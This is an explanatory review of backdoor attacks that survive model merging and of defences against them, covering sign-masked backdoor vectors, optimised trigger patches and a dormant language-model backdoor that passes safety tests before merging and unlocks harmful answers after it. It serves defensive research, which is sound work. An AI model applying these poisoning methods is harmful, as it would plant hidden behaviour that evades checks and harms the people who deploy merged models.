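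To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would need to adjust each rule's coefficient until the merged models perform equally well on the useful tasks, then compare attack success rates. No published comparison of TIES or DARE seems to have done this.

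## Do backdoors survive better when they sit in large weight changes with consistent signs?

Large weight changes help a backdoor survive a merge. The evidence that consistent signs help is less clear, because the main experiment on them chose coordinates in a way that also favoured large changes. Some backdoors depend much less on the size or signs of the weight changes, because their trigger misleads the base model even before the attacker changes any weights.

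### Ordinary backdoors are not concentrated

If ordinary backdoors sat in a few large changes, trimming would keep them and random dropping would sometimes erase them. *Backdoor Vectors* provides a test, using the sparsity scale from the discussion of trimming, which runs from 0 to 1. For n weight changes x₁ to xₙ, the score is

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers on three datasets with 100 classes each. The task vectors scored between 0.319 and 0.327, and the backdoor vectors between 0.324 and 0.333. On each dataset, the two kinds were within 0.01 of each other for both BadNets, which uses a simple fixed patch, and BadMerging, so neither backdoor was noticeably more concentrated than a useful task.

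The measure could miss a small concentrated backdoor, though, because a backdoor vector's score partly reflects random differences between training runs. Even two clean models differ in this way, and a backdoor vector includes that difference. Task vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55, which means that nearly half of a typical vector's squared length is particular to its training run.

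### Keeping the changes whose signs agree

The same paper proposes an attack, the sparse backdoor vector, that filters out some of that noise. The attacker subtracts each of several clean models, trained with different random seeds, from one backdoored model to get several backdoor vectors. The attacker then adds these vectors up, keeping only the coordinates where they all have the same sign. This strengthens the backdoor using sign agreement, which TIES uses to reduce interference between useful tasks.

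Every vector comes from the same backdoored model, so the signs agree at a coordinate only if that model's weight is higher than in every clean model or lower than in every clean model. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight by +2, +3, +4, +5 and +6 in five clean models. A change of +9 in the backdoored model passes the test because all five differences are positive, but a change of +4.5 fails because two of them are negative.

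Many coordinates pass by luck. If the backdoor had no effect on a weight, its value in the backdoored model would be like one from another clean model, and each of the six values would be equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The coordinate would then pass with probability 2/6, or 2/(k + 1) with k clean models.

"Sparse" is therefore a relative term. If the variation between runs is normally distributed at each weight, keeping this third of the coordinates would raise the sparsity score from 0.33 to about 0.55, close to the measured scores of 0.54 to 0.55 for BadMerging and about 0.53 for the fixed patch. The smallest CLIP image encoder in these tests has roughly 88 million weights, so a third is about 29 million, far too many for DARE's random dropping to erase.

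### One backdoored model among ten

In the main test, the researchers merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned for the same task. They used Task Arithmetic with a merging coefficient of 0.1, which gives a plain average of the ten models, and repeated the test for five target classes. The datasets were CIFAR100, which contains very small photographs, and ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet.

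BadMerging alone had an average attack success rate of 27% on CIFAR100 and 84% on ImageNet100. With the sparse backdoor vector, the rates were 97% and 99.99%. The fixed patch's success rate rose from about 0.2% to 12% on CIFAR100 and from 0.3% to 29% on ImageNet100, with standard deviations of 11 and 12 percentage points. The merged model's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.1 points of a clean merge's accuracy.

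The fixed patch had stronger results on other image encoders. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, its success rate rose from about 1% or less to over 99% on both datasets. On a larger CLIP model, it rose from 0.1% to 17% and 82% on the two datasets. BadMerging alone scored below 0.3% on the same model, and adding the sparse vector raised this to 32% and 94%.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the mask so that it kept the same number of coordinates, chosen at random. BadMerging then reached only 36% and 93%, and the fixed patch hardly improved. Setting two-thirds of the coordinates to zero therefore does not explain the attack's success, and *Backdoor Vectors* concludes that sign consistency is the key factor.

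### Size or sign?

The comparison with the shuffled mask can't separate the effect of consistent signs from the effect of size, because the sign mask keeps larger changes. A weight that lies outside the range of all five clean models tends to lie far from their average. Under the assumptions above, both masks keep 33% of the coordinates, but the sign mask keeps 74% of the sum's squared length and the shuffled mask keeps only 33%, so the sign-masked vector is about one and a half times as long.

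If the backdoor's shift at each weight is small compared with the variation between runs, we estimate that the sign mask again keeps 74% of the backdoor's effect and the random mask keeps 33%. Adding up five vectors multiplies the backdoor by five, so it ends up 3.7 times as strong as in a single vector with the sign mask and 1.7 times as strong with the random mask. Multiplying these figures by the merging coefficient gives the backdoor's strength in the merged model, relative to a single backdoor vector at full size.

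The table lists the results in order of this estimated strength. It includes a second set of merges, with six models for the same task and a coefficient of 0.2, whose strengths are estimated on the assumption that their sums also contained five vectors. Attack success rates are in per cent, for CIFAR100 and then ImageNet100.

| Backdoor vector | Models merged | Estimated strength | Fixed patch | BadMerging |
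|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 10 | 0.10 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 27 / 84 |
| Sum, random mask | 10 | 0.17 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 36 / 93 |
| Single | 6 | 0.20 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 35 / 97 |
| Sum, random mask | 6 | 0.33 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 55 / 99.3 |
| Sum, sign mask | 10 | 0.37 | 12 / 29 | 97 / 99.99 |
| Sum, sign mask | 6 | 0.74 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Attack success almost always rose with estimated strength, whichever mask the attacker used. It also rose steadily with the number of vectors. On CIFAR100, BadMerging succeeded 27% of the time with one vector, and 55%, 80%, 92% and 97% of the time with two, three, four and five. The estimated strength with two to five vectors was 1.9, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.7 times that with one. The size of the weight changes alone could explain this pattern.

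Sign consistency may still help backdoors survive. Between the fourth and fifth rows, the estimated strength hardly changes, but the fixed patch goes from below 1% to 12% and 29%. Alternatively, the estimate may be too low for the sign mask. If the backdoor moves some weights by more than the usual variation between runs, the mask will keep more than 74% of its effect.

The paper lacks a control that sums the five vectors without a mask. This sum would have an estimated strength of 0.5 in the ten-model merge. If size explains the results, the unmasked sum should work better than the sign-masked sum. If it works worse, the choice of coordinates matters. The paper's other baseline averages several backdoor vectors, which does not enlarge the backdoor, and it scored about the same as a single vector.

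Evidence from language models also suggests that larger weight changes help backdoors survive. In *Merge Hijacking*, the attacker enlarges the backdoor vector before adding it to the base model. Without this step, the attack worked on all triggered inputs from two partner tasks but on none from the attacker's own task. With it, the attack worked on all triggered inputs from every task. LoBAM also depends on enlargement.

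*Merge Hijacking* also keeps only part of the backdoor vector, favouring the largest weight changes. Attack success was 100% whether this step kept 30% or 80% of the weights, but fell to about 34% without it. It is hard to see why going from 80% to 100% of the weights would lower success by 66 points unless something else changed too, so the drop may not be evidence that concentrating a backdoor in large changes helps it survive.

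### Sparse backdoor vectors under TIES

The main experiments had no filter, but the appendix of *Backdoor Vectors* includes a TIES merge of ten models for the same task. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | CIFAR100, single vector | CIFAR100, sparse vector | ImageNet100, single vector | ImageNet100, sparse vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.2% | 18% | 0.3% | 20% |
| BadMerging | 58% | 99.9% | 67% | 99.98% |

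TIES did not consistently protect against backdoors. BadMerging with a single vector succeeded more often under TIES than under Task Arithmetic on CIFAR100 (58% against 27%), but less often on ImageNet100 (67% against 84%). The fixed patch with a sparse vector differed in the same directions, but by less. The paper has no DARE results.

There is no obvious reason why consistent signs should help in the TIES vote. The attacker's backdoor vectors agree with one another, but the vote compares their combined change with the changes in partner models, which the attacker hasn't seen. Size matters directly, because TIES trims the smallest changes first and gives larger ones more weight in the vote. If the attacker adds the whole sum of the backdoor vectors to a clean model, the enlarged changes will be about five times as large as a typical change in a clean task vector, by the estimate used above.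 Trimming to the top 20% would then keep roughly the largest three-fifths of them and delete nearly all the attacker's other changes.

### Triggers that already mislead the base model

BadMerging can survive merging because its trigger can be an image patch that fools the base model without any tampering, as an adversarial example does. Its survival therefore need not depend on the size or signs of its weight changes. CLIP classifies a picture by converting it into a list of numbers, called features, and comparing them with the features of each class name. Small changes to the pixels can shift the picture's features a long way. Since the base model is public, an attacker can search for a patch that makes it give the chosen answer for many different pictures.

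The attacker cannot see the partner models, but a patch designed for the base model still works on most merges because fine-tuning for unrelated tasks mostly moves the weights in unrelated directions. *BadMerging* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks. In its experiments, giving the attacker access to the partner models raised the success rate only from 98.1% to 100%.

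The attacker then fine-tunes a model so that the patch also produces the chosen answer in that model. These two steps cover the extremes of the merging coefficient. At 0 the merged model contains nothing from the attacker, so the patch has to work alone, and at 1 the attacker's weights dominate. As the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, the features of a triggered picture move gradually from one position to another. Because the boundary of the target class's region is curved, the features may leave the region along the way even if both positions are inside it. BadMerging therefore also trains on mixtures of the two sets of features. On the largest CLIP model tested, ordinary backdoor training did not reach a high success rate, and training on mixtures raised it to about 90%.

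Both parts are necessary for reliable success. The next table shows what each achieved alone in merges of six models for different tasks:

| Version of the attack | CIFAR100, Task Arithmetic | CIFAR100, TIES | ImageNet100, Task Arithmetic | ImageNet100, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch, clean model | 18% | 52% | 34% | 47% |
| Special training, ordinary patch | 22% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Both | 98% | 99% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

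The two partial attacks respond to TIES in opposite ways, probably because, as *BadMerging* notes, TIES merges stay closer to the base model. That closeness helps a patch designed for the base model but weakens a backdoor that depends on the attacker's weights.

A further test removed the attacker's model from the merge without replacing it. The CIFAR100 patch then worked on 96% of pictures under Task Arithmetic and 98% under TIES, compared with 18% and 52% when the merge included a clean CIFAR100 model. On that clean model alone, the patch worked on only 0.45%. Fine-tuning for a task evidently repairs most of the base model's weakness to the patch on that task. The attacker's main contribution on CIFAR100 may therefore be a useful model that lacks this repair.

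Deleting the attacker's changes with a filter such as TIES or DARE doesn't restore the missing repair. If the filter removed all of them, the merged model would be the one in that test, and the patch would still work on almost every picture. To measure a filter's effect on the backdoor itself, experimenters would need to test the same patch on a merge with a clean model in place of the attacker's.

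The attacker's weights contribute more when the target is a partner's task. For recognising car models, adding the attacker's model to the merge raised the patch's success rate from 61% to 96% of pictures under Task Arithmetic, and from 64% to 90% under TIES. The merge already contained a clean model for cars, which had presumably repaired part of the weakness.

*Backdoor Vectors* confirms that optimised patches can work on merges that contain only clean models, whereas the fixed patch had no effect. The optimised patches became less effective as the number of clean models grew in single-task merges, but not in merges across different tasks. This fits the idea of repair, since each additional model for the same task helps to correct the same weakness. Repair would also explain why BadMerging reached only 27% in the ten-model test on CIFAR100.

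The backdoor vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarities were 0.60 to 0.72 for optimised patches and 0.39 to 0.47 for fixed patches. Adding one optimised attack's vector to a model also strengthened another optimised attack, especially when both had the same target class. If these attacks exploit the same weakness in the base model, we would expect them to change the weights in similar ways. But part of the similarity may be an artefact, because backdoor vectors computed by subtracting the same clean model share that model's random variation, which alone could give a similarity of about 0.5.

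All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *BadMerging* suggests that a similar attack could work on text generation but doesn't test it. The version that *Merge Hijacking* tried on language models had no optimised trigger, and it failed even before merging.

### How the three explanations fit together

Size, weaknesses in the base model and training for robustness can all help a backdoor survive, and a simple model shows how they combine. Suppose a triggered picture gets the attacker's answer when

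a + c · s > m

Here a is the trigger's push towards that answer without the attacker's weights, and s is the extra push from those weights at full strength. The effective coefficient c is the share of s left after merging, and m is the push needed to overcome the ordinary evidence in the picture. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) gives some support for treating the pushes separately, since it found that the weights of CLIP models can be split linearly into a clean and a triggered component.

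If m = 1 and s = 2.5, a fixed patch (a = 0) works only when c is above 0.4. Making the backdoor vector 3.7 times as strong lowers that threshold to about 0.11. An optimised patch with a = 0.8 lowers it to 0.08 without strengthening the vector. These values are only illustrative. Because m varies between real images, the success rate usually rises gradually as c increases instead of jumping from 0% to 100%.

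If the attacker trains the trigger to work at many values of c, as in RogueMerge, we can no longer assume that the push shrinks in proportion to c.

The fixed-patch results on ConvNeXt show that strengthening the backdoor vector can be enough for a backdoor to survive merging, even without a weakness in the base model. RogueMerge's results in language models show that a backdoor can also survive with neither that weakness nor a few unusually large weight changes, although the overall size of its weight changes still matters. In image classifiers, an optimised patch can produce most of the attack's effect before the attacker changes any weights.

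TIES and DARE mainly affect c. Neither is designed to reduce a, and where a alone exceeds m, the attack would still work even if c were 0.

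## What can someone merging models do about it?

Changing the settings of a TIES or DARE merge offers limited protection, because most changes that weaken the backdoor also weaken the useful tasks. The main exception is adding clean models for the attacker's own task. Purpose-built defences can do much better. One cut the success rate of a strong attack on merged image classifiers from almost 100% to about 1%. But researchers have tested most of these defences only on classifiers, and the few tests on language models that write text gave weaker results.

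### Changing the merge settings

Stricter trimming has two opposite effects in TIES. It deletes more of a spread backdoor, but it also deletes more of the partner models' changes, so the disjoint mean dilutes the rest of the backdoor less. Multiplying the earlier estimates for these two steps gives the share of a backdoor's effect that reaches a merge of four models with λ = 1:

| Share of changes kept | Spread backdoor | Concentrated backdoor |
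|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 44% | 46% |
| 20% | 48% | 68% |
| 10% | 38% | 71% |
| 5% | 26% | 67% |

The useful tasks keep about the same share as the spread backdoor, so trimming that backdoor removes about as much useful learning. Keeping 5% instead of 20% nearly halves the spread backdoor but barely reduces the concentrated one. Keeping 50% looks better than either, because it reduces the concentrated backdoor by a third and does little harm to the useful tasks. These are estimates from the simplified example, and nobody has tested them against real backdoors. Stricter trimming may also give better performance on the useful tasks, as it did in the tests by Yadav, Tam and colleagues.

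Raising DARE's drop rate is a poor defence because it tends to ruin the useful tasks before it reliably erases a backdoor. In DARE-TIES, a lower rate is probably safer because more of the other models' changes remain to dilute the backdoor, but this also weakens the useful tasks.

A smaller merging coefficient shrinks everything the attacker's model contributes. With a coefficient of 0.3, Task Arithmetic already stops backdoors from ordinary poisoned fine-tuning in language models, but lowering the coefficient helps less against attacks designed for merging. Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient of the attacker's model from 0.25 to 0.4, keeping the other models' coefficients fixed, and their attack worked across the whole range, with a slight drop at the low end. They consider a coefficient of 0.1 unrealistic because the model would then contribute too little to performance on its own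 task. Anyone who could accept that loss could also leave the model out. For image triggers that already fool the base model, even a coefficient of zero may not help.

Voting by count needs no extra computing, but by the earlier estimate, it removes only about one in eight of a backdoor's surviving changes with three partners.

### Adding more models

Merging more models can defeat even a recent attack. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that makes a merged language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. It succeeded on 91.67% of triggered requests in a merge of two models and on none in a merge of seven. Zhang and colleagues' trigger-free version of their attack, which weakens the merged model's safety training, lost effectiveness more slowly. Its success rate fell from 88%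 to 63.8% as they increased the number of merged tasks to five.

If the partner models do other tasks, each one added also dilutes the useful abilities and creates more sign conflicts. Partners that do the same task as the attacker's model avoid much of this, because averaging shrinks the backdoor but keeps the useful changes that the models share. In *Backdoor Vectors*, BadMerging succeeded only 27% of the time in the ten-model merges on CIFAR100, and the merged models lost no accuracy.

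The method needs several independent models for the same task, which may not exist for an unusual skill. It also fails if the attacker has strengthened the backdoor enough, as with the sparse backdoor vectors described earlier.

### Limiting the size of each task vector

A size limit scales down any task vector that is longer than a chosen maximum C:

τ′ = τ · min(1, C/‖τ‖)

Here ‖τ‖ is the Euclidean norm. The limit shrinks all changes in an oversized vector by the same factor, so it acts as a smaller merging coefficient for the models that have moved furthest from the base. In TIES, it would also remove those models' extra voting power.

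Zhang and colleagues tried three limits on Task Arithmetic merges that contained their backdoor. They report usefulness as the merged model's average score relative to the base model's, with the base model at 100:

| Limit | Attack success rate | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 130 |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 123 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 112 |

They call this trade-off "prohibitive", but they measure the loss from a score of 132, which the attacker's training had raised. A merge of clean models with no limit scored 123. At a limit of 1.0, the compromised merge was therefore as useful as a clean one, and its backdoor worked less than half as often as it did without the limit. At 0.5, the backdoor was gone and the merge still beat the base model by 12%.

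A cautious user would apply the limit to every merge, though, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how it affects clean ones. If a clean merge lost as many points as the compromised one did, it would score 114 at a limit of 1.0 and 103 at 0.5. A limit of 0.5 would then cancel nearly all the benefit of merging, and "prohibitive" would be fair. A limit of 1.0 would still leave more than half of the benefit.

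The attacker in these tests didn't prepare for a size limit. An attacker who expected one could train a shorter task vector from the start, and no published test has measured how well that would work. A limit should work better against attacks that depend on enlarging the backdoor vector, such as LoBAM, because it reverses the enlargement.

### Resetting suspect weights

A size limit affects both useful changes and backdoor changes. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* proposes a method for image classifiers, Defense-Aware Merging, that tries to find the backdoor's weights and reset only those to their base values.

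The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method first creates a substitute for each task, a perturbation that disrupts the merged model's output when added to that task's images. Weights that support a backdoor should be unusually sensitive to it. The method then alternates between learning two masks. One marks weights where the tasks interfere with each other, and the other marks weights that are sensitive to the perturbation. Finally, it resets all the marked weights.

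Learning the masks takes unlabelled pictures from every task but no training data. Without labels, the method can't check whether an answer is right, so it rewards confident answers. It does this by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions,

−Σ p · log p

where p is the probability of each class. The entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Confidence is an imperfect guide here, because a backdoored model may be just as confident in the attacker's answer.

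Compared with existing merge methods, Defense-Aware Merging lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by only about 1%. But in the paper's main experiment, the backdoors added about 38 points to the attack success rate even under the most accurate existing merge, so a 10-point reduction would remove only about a quarter of their effect.

### Subtracting a backdoor vector

If adding a backdoor vector to a model implants a backdoor, subtracting a similar vector might weaken one. *Backdoor Vectors* uses this idea as a defence. The defender plants a simple backdoor of their own, such as one triggered by a white square, in a model trained on any convenient dataset, then subtracts the resulting backdoor vector from the merged model. They don't need the attacker's trigger, target class or data, only some overlap between the two backdoors. As evidence of such overlap, the paper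 reports that adding a simple fixed-patch vector strengthened attacks with optimised triggers, although the reverse didn't happen.

The defence had a modest effect on BadMerging. In merges of ten models for the same task, two versions of it cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 67% and 65% on ImageNet100, and from 27% to 21% and 17% on CIFAR100. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The defence had almost no effect on sparse backdoor vectors on ImageNet100, which succeeded more than 99.8% of the time with or without it.

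Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in an outside test, *From Parameters to Feature Space*, which applied the subtraction to a Task Arithmetic merge of six image classifiers for different tasks. BadMerging's success rate fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. They had tuned the strength of the subtraction and chosen twice the full vector, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. On a larger CLIP model, the attack's success rate rose slightly after the subtraction, from 85% to 90%.

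### Adding a model trained to resist triggers

Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that adds a vector instead of subtracting one. The defender trains an extra model to answer correctly despite a trigger-like disturbance, then mixes it into the finished merge.

The disturbance comes from the merged model itself. Zhu and colleagues divide the model's internal features into those it needs for ordinary classification and the rest. They then look for a disturbance that strongly shifts the rest and leaves the ordinary ones alone, as a hidden trigger might. The extra model starts from the base model and learns from 10,000 general photographs, with and without the disturbance. Its training also covers mixtures of its own features with those of the merged model, so that the protection survives the final step:

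θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − w) · τₘ + w · τₐ

Here τₘ is the merged model's total change from the base model, τₐ is the extra model's, and w is the extra model's share. Against BadMerging, w was 0.5, which by itself halves the backdoor's changes as well as the useful ones. The results were much better than for subtraction:

| Merge method | Attack success, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
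|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |
| TIES | 99.7% → 1.1% | 59.4% → 56.5% |
| DELLA | 99.8% → 1.2% | 62.0% → 57.4% |

Removing the attacker's model would not be expected to bring the rates this low, because the trigger already fooled a clean classifier on 79% of pictures in the target task, recognising car models. The extra model evidently reduces the base model's own weakness to such patches, which neither TIES nor DARE can do.

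The average accuracy doesn't show how much the losses varied between tasks. In the TIES merge, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 46.9% to 35.4%, while accuracy on pets rose slightly. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the backdoor to resemble ordinary features and survive the mixing. The attack still succeeded only 2.4% of the time. Other attackers may find better ways around the defence, but few defences for merging have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. The experiments don't include DARE or language models.

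### Retraining a suspect model before the merge

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data before merging it may not remove a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker's model on clean instruction-following examples, the backdoor still worked on 98.3% of triggered prompts after the merge, compared with 99.3% without the extra training. Training for longer didn't help. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the backdoor's weights. This attack also makes the backdoor robust to moderate changes in the weights, and fine-tuning usually makes only moderate ones.

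Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of another model (the teacher), worked better. The teacher here was a smaller instruction-tuned version of Llama. Attack success after the merge fell to 59.8%, which is still serious, and relative usefulness fell only from 132 to 130. For the same loss of usefulness, the loosest size limit reduced attack success only to 80%. But distillation requires a trusted teacher and a training run for every suspect model, which uses up much of the computation that merging saves.

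### Combining whole modules instead of averaging

Module switching builds the combined model from whole parts of the originals. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut running through several parts of a network, and that taking neighbouring parts from different models breaks the shortcut.

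A network with two linear layers shows the difference from averaging. If fine-tuning changes the layers' weights W₁ and W₂ by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the network computes approximately

W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁

leaving out the product of the two changes, which is small. Suppose one model has a backdoor, and the first layer's change supplies 80% of its effect. Averaging that model with a clean one halves both of the last two terms, so 50% of the backdoor's effect remains. Switching layers keeps one term whole and removes the other, which leaves either 80% or 20%, depending on which layer comes from which model. The better choice is never worse than the average, but the defender has to find it.

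For real networks, Li and colleagues run an automatic search for arrangements that seldom place neighbouring modules from the same model together. The search takes 2.6 hours for two models on one processor, but its result can be reused for any pair with the same architecture. Choosing among the candidate models requires 20 to 50 clean examples per class. They estimate what a backdoor's internal features would look like and pick the candidate whose features are least similar.

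They compared the method with plain averaging, TIES and DARE on pairs of models for the same task. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the two attacks where both models have a backdoor:

| Models combined | Plain average | TIES | DARE | Module switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: clean + rare words | 39.3% | 69.2% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Text: rare words + inserted sentence | 31.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 22.0% |
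| Text: rare words + synonyms | 62.2% | 77.1% | 61.4% | 40.4% |
| Images: fixed patch + object | 39.6% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 18.5% |
| Images: fixed patch + warping | 12.2% | 11.3% | 46.7% | 11.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs varied by at most about one percentage point across the methods. Even a clean image classifier would give the attacker's answer on about 10% of triggered pictures, so in the last row only DARE left much of a backdoor.

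TIES preserved more of the text backdoors than plain averaging did, which is consistent with the earlier estimates. In a merge of two models, averaging keeps 50% of a backdoor's effect, while TIES with λ = 1 keeps roughly 59% to 83%. So a plain average is a better choice than TIES for someone who only wants to clean up two models for the same task, and module switching is better than either.

These tests don't show whether switching can combine different skills, which is the usual purpose of a TIES or DARE merge. A module taken whole from a mathematics model contains nothing that a medical model learned in the same module. An attacker who knows the arrangement could also put the backdoor into the modules that will be used. Li and colleagues address this by generating different arrangements from different random seeds, which remained effective in their test.

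### Checking the models and the merge

Comparing weights and testing each model before a merge can catch crude attacks. A task vector much longer than the others is suspicious, as is a model that performs badly on its advertised task, as the LoBAM upload did. Better attacks pass these checks. Zhang and colleagues measured the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between each task vector and the others in the merge. The malicious vector's distance always fell within the range of the clean ones. Fine-tuning on different tasks already changes weights in almost unrelated directions, so one more unrelated vector doesn't stand out. Current backdoor scanners have also missed some of these backdoors.

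A clean test result on the uploaded model may be correct and still be little evidence that the merged model is safe. Chen and colleagues built a backdoor that is dormant in the uploaded model, which refused every harmful request in their tests, with or without the trigger. After that model was merged with one or two clean models, harmful requests containing the trigger succeeded 86% to 95% of the time under TIES and 88% to 95% under DARE. Pruning the merged model helped under Task Arithmetic and DARE but worked poorly under TIES.

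Their results with a detector called BEAT show why the merged model needs its own test. BEAT looks for prompts that change a model's behaviour as a trigger would. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random untriggered one, so guessing gives 50%. BEAT scored 50% to 57% on the three uploaded models and 94% to 100% on the merged models.

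The most reliable precaution is to know where the models come from. Models from one's own training runs or from an established publisher carry less risk than anonymous uploads. A good benchmark score doesn't show that a model is safe, because an attacker's model can score well too. The model's ancestry also matters, since a trustworthy team may have fine-tuned a backdoored parent. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which presents a defence for merged image generators, notes that earlier defences for such models don't identify which of several unverified sources is the risky one.

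If an unverified model has a skill worth including, the evidence favours merging it with clean models for the same task and limiting the size of its task vector. The person merging the models should then test the exact weights they will deploy. Changing a coefficient, a partner model or DARE's random draw produces a different model, and earlier tests may not apply to it.

Running the same tests on a merge without the unverified model can help reveal a backdoor. In one of Chen and colleagues' TIES merges, the compromised model answered about 17% of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for the clean merge. Their merges based on Qwen showed no such warning sign. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so monitoring needs to continue once the model is in use. BEAT is better suited to that stage than to a check before release, because it can only flag a triggered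 prompt when one arrives.
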